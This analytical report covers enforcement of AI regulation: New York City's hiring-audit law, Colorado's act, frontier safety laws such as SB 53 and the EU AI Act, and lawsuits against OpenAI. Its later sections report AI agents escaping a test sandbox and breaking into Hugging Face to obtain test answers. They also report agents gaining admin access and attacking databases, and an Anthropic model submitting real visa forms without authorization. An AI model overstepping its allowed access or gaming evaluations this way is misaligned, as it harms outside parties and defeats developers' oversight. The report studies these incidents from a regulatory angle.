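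Money would do less to improve complaints. The city can train hotline operators cheaply, but a rejected applicant usually doesn't know what score the software gave them, let alone how it scored everyone else. The bias that an impact ratio measures appears only when someone compares many applicants. On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, DCWP invites people to report an employer that used a tool without giving notice, but an applicant who got no notice may not know that the employer used one.

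The agency could instead use extra staff to investigate without waiting for a complaint, but its power to do so is disputed. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no proactive investigatory powers, while the Comptroller concluded that the agency may act on its own initiative. The Comptroller's reading seems better, because the law's text does not make enforcement depend on a complaint and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas.

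Even with subpoenas and more staff, the agency would struggle to apply the definition of a covered tool, because it would have to establish how much weight each employer's recruiters gave the software. If that took an investigator two weeks per employer, ten investigators could check about 250 of the city's many thousands of employers a year. An employer could also change the weight on paper after the visit.

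Changing the law would help more. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Officials would then need to prove only that the employer had the software switched on, which the vendor's invoices and records could show. But employers would have to pay for audits of tools that hardly affect whom they hire. It would be cheaper to make every employer that uses scoring software file a signed statement explaining why the law does or does not apply. Officials could check a sample and penalize false statements.

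### What the agency has done since

DCWP now has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the agency's budget and staff, that it has a new Research and Analytics Division, and that automated decisions are among Levine's early priorities. The division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. That case suggests what analysts can achieve when a company keeps detailed records of work and pay, but records of how recruiters use a score are likely to be much thinner.

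This new capacity has not yet led to a well-known case under Local Law 144. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action, and the Comptroller called such actions rare. The city also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Colorado's AI Act and other later laws

Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An employer therefore cannot comply with the Illinois law merely by publishing a bad audit result.

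Colorado went further in 2024 with the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI. It would have required companies that used such systems in important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk-management programs and assess their systems' effects (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). These duties never took effect. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which applies to decisions from January 1, 2027.

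Colorado's new law drops the duty of care, the risk programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the Attorney General, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. It still requires companies to notify people and, after an unfavorable decision, to explain what part the software played. That gives rejected applicants in Colorado more grounds for complaint than those in New York. But an explanation of one decision does not show whether results differ between groups, and the law no longer requires companies to check for such differences.

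Colorado's definition is harder to avoid than New York's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that it covers a tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. The résumé scorer with 30 percent of the weight would probably qualify. California's rules, which start on the same day, cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decisions. A business can avoid them by having a person review the output along with other relevant information, provided that person understands the output and has the authority to change the result. Officials would again have to find out whether the person reviewed anything before approving the result.

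Colorado's draft rules also contain a presumption that a tool influenced the decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asks the state to narrow it. If the presumption remains, companies will in some cases have to show that the law does not apply to them, whereas New York City left its own agency to show that its law does apply.

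Enforcement in Colorado still depends on the Attorney General, who alone can bring a case. According to Crenshaw, the office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Until 2030, companies also have 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated (Sun Media, 2026). A company unsure whether the law covers its software can therefore wait for the state to ask, and will probably pay no penalty if it then complies.

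## The first enforcement record of frontier AI laws

Unlike New York City's hiring law, which gave officials a ratio they could recalculate, the laws for frontier developers mostly have no number to check. They require a company to write its own safety plan, hold the company to that plan, and rely on it to report when something goes wrong. California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws follow in January 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2, 2026. The enforcement record is short, but it already includes a serious incident that, according to California officials, nobody had to report to the state.

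### What the laws require

The three state laws are similar because lawmakers borrowed from other states. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* explains that negotiators changed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match many of SB 53's provisions, and Illinois used both laws as models. New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds audits, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

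California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which it would consider a model capable of causing a catastrophe, the precautions it would then take, and how it manages the danger of using models inside the company. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

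The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models create. Developers that signed the Code of Practice have also promised to write a safety framework and share it with the Commission's AI Office.

| | California | New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
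| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that Illinois and New York both give developers 72 hours to report an incident. California gives them 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, and Forkast reports the same limit in Illinois.

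The European and California laws differ far more in their fines than in their duties. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, saved $5 million by skipping its cyberattack test. If its turnover is $50 billion, the largest European fine is $1.5 billion, so even a 1-in-300 chance of paying it would cancel the saving. A single California fine would not cancel the saving even if Larkfield were certain to pay it.

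### Promises the developer writes itself

Officials who hold a company to its own plan only have to compare what it promised with what it did. They don't have to decide how much safety is enough, which is the hardest question in AI regulation. John Bailey, who wrote AEI's October 2026 comparison of the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

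Under SB 53, developers choose what to promise. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law sets no minimum. A developer could announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and it would comply as long as it meant what it wrote.

Suppose Larkfield releases four models a year. If it promises in its framework to run a $5 million cyberattack test before each release, it must either spend $20 million a year or risk up to $4 million in fines, assuming one violation per release. If it promises to test "where appropriate", it can skip every test and will probably owe nothing. Before SB 53, breaking the specific promise would have damaged only Larkfield's reputation. The law therefore makes specific promises riskier but adds almost no risk to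 vague ones.

A developer can also withdraw a promise. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Under that wording, Larkfield could drop the test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and announce the change four weeks later. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments with the model, so a careful reader might notice the missing test before the announcement.

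Audits do not solve this problem. Auditors in Illinois will check whether companies comply with their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that Larkfield did everything it had promised, even though it had promised very little.

Some pressures favor specific promises. Large customers and insurers may ask for them, and because frameworks are public, journalists and competitors can point out how little a vague one contains. But none of these pressures comes from the state, and they are weakest for a developer whose main danger is to people who aren't its customers.

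### The Midas Project's accusation

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation rests on the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI had published in May. In it, OpenAI committed to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would then assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier would require particular precautions.

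OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety reports for these models contained no tiers for any of the four dangers.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages serious risks, and that the new framework explained how its practices met specific legal requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the older document, and had put Astra in the highest category for cyberattacks. That weakens the accusation where the two documents cover the same danger. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI's answer does not explain that omission.

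Outsiders cannot tell which duty OpenAI might have broken. If it assigned the tiers but kept them private, it may have followed its framework and still violated the separate duty to publish a summary of its assessments and their results. If it never assigned them, it broke the framework. The Attorney General could settle this by asking for the assessments, and his staff would not need to understand how the models work.

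The possible penalty is small. Three releases could mean three violations and $3 million in fines, or at most $12 million if a court counted each missing tier separately.

The case supports both views of the law. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, could check OpenAI's promise by reading public documents, much as the Oxford researchers checked overdue drug trials, but only because the promise was specific. It would have had nothing to check if OpenAI had promised only to "consider relevant risks", and OpenAI could avoid similar accusations by deleting the tiers from its framework.

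### The Hugging Face break-in

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a test OpenAI ran in July 2026 to see how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test used agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. Researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

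The agents escaped from the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and data, to get the test answers instead of solving the tasks. As far as is known, nobody had told them to do this.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, saying an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack. OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own, and published a fuller account on August 26. According to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), published on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, safety experts who investigated found that OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communications during testing in May and let the training continue. Hugging Face did not publicly seek damages and worked with OpenAI to repair the harm.

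The public first heard about the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face. Like the employers and buyers whose records exposed tax evasion, Hugging Face had its own evidence and no reason to protect the other party. If the agents had escaped without entering anyone else's computers, OpenAI might have been the only one to know.

Other incidents became public although no law required anyone to report them. Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, had found the real form online and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, and the government processed none of them (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public has learned of the recent incidents only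 through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators.

### Why California did not require a report

California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, as Pho reported in September. The act recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this causes death or injury;
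- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the provision on deception could apply. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way.

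Arnold and Llerena analyze each element of that provision. The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which may have been deception, but they may also have used whatever means they could find without hiding anything. It is unclear from public accounts which happened. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. The hardest element to satisfy is the greater risk of catastrophe, because a break-in with limited damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

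The opposing argument is reasonable, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without supervision or escaping its developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. The main difference between this incident and the one the legislature feared was size. A court might decide that a successful small attack shows that a large one has become more likely, but it would still have to find deception.

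The larger problem is that officials can't decide whether a report was due without facts they would normally get from the report. The evidence of whether the agents hid their actions is in their logs, which OpenAI holds. A developer that interprets its own logs in its favor can conclude that nothing reportable happened, and the state will rarely know enough to disagree.

California would have learned little even from a mandatory report. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list questions such a report could leave unanswered, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar events had happened before.

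Reports that reach California are exempt from public records requests under the act, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. If few developers report anything, those totals will be as hard to interpret as the count of hiring audits in New York City.

### Reportable in Europe, at least this time

OpenAI notified the European authorities of the break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concludes that it was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

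The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a reporting form and says that filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing. The definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). A break-in that exposes data but destroys nothing does not easily fit any of these categories. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI had signed, does cover serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signatories five days to make a first report.

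The Act also has a gap for unreleased models. As 虎嗅网 explains, its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Hugging Face case involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model, and OpenAI had already released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If only the unreleased model had escaped, the danger to Hugging Face would have been the same, but OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the reporting duty did not apply.

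The dispute over which incidents count as serious has already come up again. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, so the missing report is not necessarily a violation.

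### Models that never leave the company

Developers often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that officials need information about these models to show that a law applies, but can demand that information only if the law applies.

Suppose California suspects that Larkfield is using a powerful unreleased model to write its software. The records that would show whether the model passed SB 53's computing threshold are on Larkfield's servers, which the act gives the state no right to inspect. In Europe, the AI Office can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, but Larkfield could reply that its model is a research prototype and therefore outside the definition. To test that reply, the office would also need information that Larkfield holds, namely how its staff use the model.

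SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty triggered by an assessment gives companies a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly, unless the law also sets a minimum standard. The law also requires developers to describe their internal risk management in their frameworks, but this helps only if the frameworks contain specific commitments.

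A public register would partly break this circularity, because a developer that had to register would itself establish that the law applied to it. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the federal FRONTIER bill would create such a register for large developers. If a developer made a false entry, the violation would be easy to prove once the truth came out.

In California, the Attorney General could also get around the problem by using his general investigative powers. Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and later subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its models' security and risks (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued the company in November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He took these steps even though the state believed the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.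 But an investigator needs a reason to start, and in this case Hugging Face had publicly provided one.

### What employees may report

When an incident has no outside victim, an employee may be the only person willing to tell the authorities. SB 53 bars developers from punishing a covered employee who reports a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. These protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, so they may not help Larkfield's engineer.

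If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors every quarter. They need not inform an officer or director whom the report accuses.

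Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois also provides confidential channels and protection against retaliation. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

These rules help a regulator with few experts because an employee can tell it which document to request. But an employee is safest when reporting a clear violation, and most of the conduct in the Hugging Face case may not have violated SB 53. An engineer who thinks a sandbox is too weak would have to argue that the weakness creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If the employer disagrees, the engineer might not know whether the law protected the report until a court ruled. California and Illinois could reduce that uncertainty by also protecting reports of any model that escapes its controls, whatever the damage.

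### European enforcement since August

The AI Office now has stronger formal powers over model developers than any American state. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. It can also fine a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers, which is useful to an office that cannot yet judge the models.

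So far the office has mostly requested information. On August 29, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed the first requests. According to 虎嗅网, they went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers and focused on systemic risk. The Commission did not publish the full list of recipients.

In October, Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarizes Euronews's original report. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had first looked at documents the companies provided voluntarily and found them insufficient. It is unclear from public accounts whether these were new requests or part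 of the August round.

Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the two incidents. If the companies answer anyway, the AI Office will learn something but will not have established that it can compel an answer about an internal test. If one refuses, the office will have to defend its reading of the definition, possibly in court. That would take longer, but a ruling would be more useful to the office than another voluntary reply.

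No fine or order restricting a model had become public by early December. Four months is too short to call this a failure, since investigators have to read the companies' answers before they can act on them. If 30 companies each sent 1,000 pages and a specialist could analyze 50 pages a day, one person would need 600 working days, or nearly three years, to read everything once. Ten specialists with no other work could do it in about three months.

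### Evidence nobody has to keep

By the time officials learn of an incident, the evidence may be gone. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must preserve. SB 53's only retention rule requires developers that remove secrets from published documents to keep the full versions for five years.

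For an incident like the one at Hugging Face, an investigator would want the agents' complete logs, the instructions staff gave them, the sandbox settings and a copy of the exact model. A developer might routinely delete some of these, or overwrite the version of the model involved by training it further. Companies generally have to keep evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit, but a developer may not foresee one if nobody outside the company knows about the incident.

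A duty to preserve this material would be cheap to comply with. If the logs filled 10 terabytes and storage cost $20 per terabyte a month, keeping them for five years would cost $12,000. The duty would also be easier to enforce than a duty to be safe, because an official can ask for a named file and see whether it exists. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced on July 23, would require developers to preserve forensic records, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

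Even complete records need someone to examine them, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation after an incident. It describes the inquiries into some recent incidents as voluntary and limited. In both Europe and California, the main account of why a company's precautions failed can come from the company itself.

### Proposed repairs

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), about a month after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had also endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A large company may favor stricter rules because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. But OpenAI also had a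 respectable reason. Arnold and Llerena observe that under voluntary reporting, a company that discloses an incident attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. Requiring every developer to report incidents removes that disadvantage.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it is a mistake that the law doesn't cover the break-in. Pho reports that Wiener blames Newsom's decision to veto an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, and sign the narrower law instead.

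Newsom has since moved toward a broader law. On November 18 he released a report that California's Government Operations Agency had prepared with outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists its main recommendations:

- the state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies;
- companies should undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment;
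- companies should report more kinds of incident;
- the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Baseline standards would stop a developer from complying by promising almost nothing. But California would then have to decide what counts as adequate safety, which SB 53 avoided. The report relies on independent testers for much of the expertise this would take. Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up two new laws on outside verification, SB 813 and AB 1405.

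A shutdown order is easy to understand but hard to enforce against an internal model, because officials would have to know that the model existed and confirm that no copy was still running. A cap on self-improvement would be even harder to enforce, because an agency would have to know how much of a developer's research was being done by the developer's own models, and distinguish ordinary automated programming from the design of a successor.

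A regulator with little capacity could start by widening incident reporting. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report unexpected behavior that reveals dangerous abilities or security failures, even if it causes no harm. In urgent cases, a developer could send a brief notice first and a full account later. The FRONTIER bill takes a similar approach, with a 72-hour deadline and four triggers, three of which require no harm. This would bring in more reports of minor events, so an agency would need staff to sort them. The simplest test to begin with is whether a model gained access to a system it was not supposed to reach. The Hugging Face and Anthropic visa application incidents would both qualify, and neither company would have to decide whether its model had "deceived" anyone.

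The White House has demanded faster disclosure without a new statute. According to Hoefer, after Anthropic's announcement the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defense official in charge of designing a process. Federal agencies published voluntary practices soon afterward. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

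### Gathering evidence first

Defenders of SB 53 answer that the law was never meant to prevent every incident. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes it as structured transparency that builds the evidence for later regulation. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain that if lawmakers write detailed rules too early, they may lock in methods that don't work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. Making companies disclose their practices lets lawmakers learn more before they write detailed rules. They call SB 53 a first step and acknowledge that California must still ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

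This defense works better for the low fines and lack of minimum standards than for the reporting threshold. A law meant to gather evidence should at least have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in, which was among the most informative events of the law's first year. The published frameworks were more useful, because the Midas Project could use them to compare OpenAI's promises with its safety reports.

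SB 53 provides only a limited way to update its rules as regulators learn more. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The department is not required to review the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 also gives the Office of Emergency Services no general power to widen the reporting threshold, so the legislature would have to do that.

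## Lawsuits and consumer-protection cases against AI developers

California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but the state still sued the company over the break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and an 1872 public nuisance statute, both of which predate AI. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

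### What California has to prove

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. Judges have not settled on a single test of unfairness, but they often weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. Fraud is easier to prove here than in an ordinary fraud case because the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone believed them or lost money.

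To prove a public nuisance, the state must show that OpenAI created or helped create a condition that harms a considerable number of people at once. The harm must be substantial, and unreasonable given the activity's benefits. The classic example is a factory whose fumes drift over a town.

The nuisance claim looks harder to win because the attack on Hugging Face injured one company and is over. Bonta therefore argues that OpenAI's testing is a continuing danger to anyone who relies on a computer system or an internet connection. Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it did not think nuisance law covered the sale of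 a lawful product. California's complaint is about how OpenAI ran its own tests, which is more like running a factory than selling a product.

### The allegations and OpenAI's reply

Bonta alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also alleges that agents attacked foreign government databases containing health information, and that some gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring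 its own Preparedness Framework called for.

The deception claim suits a regulator who knows less than the company, because a judge can compare what OpenAI said about its monitoring with what its records show, without deciding how strong a sandbox ought to be. This can make a safety promise enforceable even if no statute required it. As with SB 53, a company can lower its risk by promising less, but being vague doesn't protect it completely. If Larkfield, the invented developer, assured customers that it "takes testing seriously" just after skipping its cyberattack test, a court could still find the statement misleading.

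OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to "single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). He also said the company takes misalignment seriously and has shared information with the Attorney General. If other laboratories have similar incidents, that could help OpenAI argue that its testing was reasonable by industry standards, but it would not answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own monitoring.

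### What OpenAI could have to pay or change

The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Headwaters Wire. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the penalties would come to $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted 100,000 customers who saw a misleading statement, the total would be $500 million. California courts have counted in the second way before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, largely by counting the individual marketing materials the company distributed.

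Larkfield saved $5 million by skipping its test, so it would take 2,000 violations at the Unfair Competition Law's maximum of $2,500 each to cancel the saving. A company with many customers could reach that number with one misleading web page, whereas SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation might limit the state to $1 million for the same page. But a judge can set a much lower penalty under the Unfair Competition Law after considering how serious the conduct was and what the company can afford.

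California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and it wants an injunction (a court order) requiring the company to change how it tests its models. The knowledge gap would make an order for "adequate safeguards" hard to check, because someone would have to decide what was adequate. An order to cut test machines off from the internet, keep all logs and report every escape would be easier to check. The judge could also appoint an outside expert to monitor compliance, at OpenAI's expense.

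### Subpoenas, discovery and the 80 incidents

An agency can issue an investigative subpoena, a demand for documents or testimony, before it sues anyone. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI. Bonta had to show only that he had authority to conduct the investigation, that the material was relevant to it, and that the request was specific enough to answer, without having to show that the company had broken the law.

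A company that refuses a subpoena faces no automatic penalty, so the Attorney General depends largely on cooperation until a judge orders the company to comply. The Attorney General must ask for that order, and the company can object that the request is too broad or covers confidential legal advice. If the company disobeys the order, it is in contempt of court and the judge can fine it.

Bonta says OpenAI did not give him enough information. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages about selected incidents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI withheld details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". No judge has decided whether OpenAI's response was lawful.

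According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is far more incidents than the public knew about, but without the details officials cannot tell how serious most of them were. An agent that reached a forbidden website for a few seconds might count the same as one that attacked a hospital. The figure also doesn't show how often OpenAI lost control, which depends on how many tests it ran. If it ran 8,000 comparable tests, the rate was about one in 100, but if it ran 800,000, the rate was about one in 10,000.

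Filing a lawsuit lets the state use discovery, the process through which the Vioxx plaintiffs obtained Merck's internal analyses. If OpenAI refused a proper request for documents or testimony, California's lawyers would ask the judge to order it to comply. If OpenAI disobeyed that order, the judge could make it pay the state's legal costs, bar it from using certain evidence, treat a disputed fact as proven or, in an extreme case, decide the whole suit against it.

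A judge's power to treat a disputed fact as proven is especially useful when the defendant knows more than the court. If OpenAI failed to obey an order to hand over its monitoring logs, for example, the judge could assume that nobody had been watching the agents, without knowing how to read a log. Judges normally reserve this power for companies that have defied an earlier order, and they would be reluctant to use it if the company had deleted the logs in the ordinary course of business before anyone could foresee a lawsuit.

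Discovery may also never get that far. OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the suit by arguing that its alleged conduct would be legal even if every allegation were true. If the case continues, the judge can keep trade secrets confidential, so the state's lawyers may learn a great deal that legislators and other regulators never see.

The work is also expensive. The complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta, and they will need technical experts. Smaller states can share some of the cost. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes 15 states that jointly demanded answers about the Hugging Face break-in.

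### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026. It accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceptive practices, negligence and creating a public nuisance, among other things, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). Eight more states sued in their own courts on October 14. They allege that OpenAI misled consumers about the safety of ChatGPT, which they say can reinforce delusions and encourage self-harm (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

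This kind of case can be costly for a large company. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the same approach won $942 million from Meta. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

Florida's case also shows that a lawsuit can quickly affect a developer, though the effect may not prove much. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had added safeguards. California's complaint dates the pause from September 25 to October 1, according to Headwaters Wire. No court had ordered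 the pause, so OpenAI did not have to show a judge what had changed before it resumed. Florida's request is still pending.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, is also investigating. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). The agency has not announced a finding against Anthropic or OpenAI.

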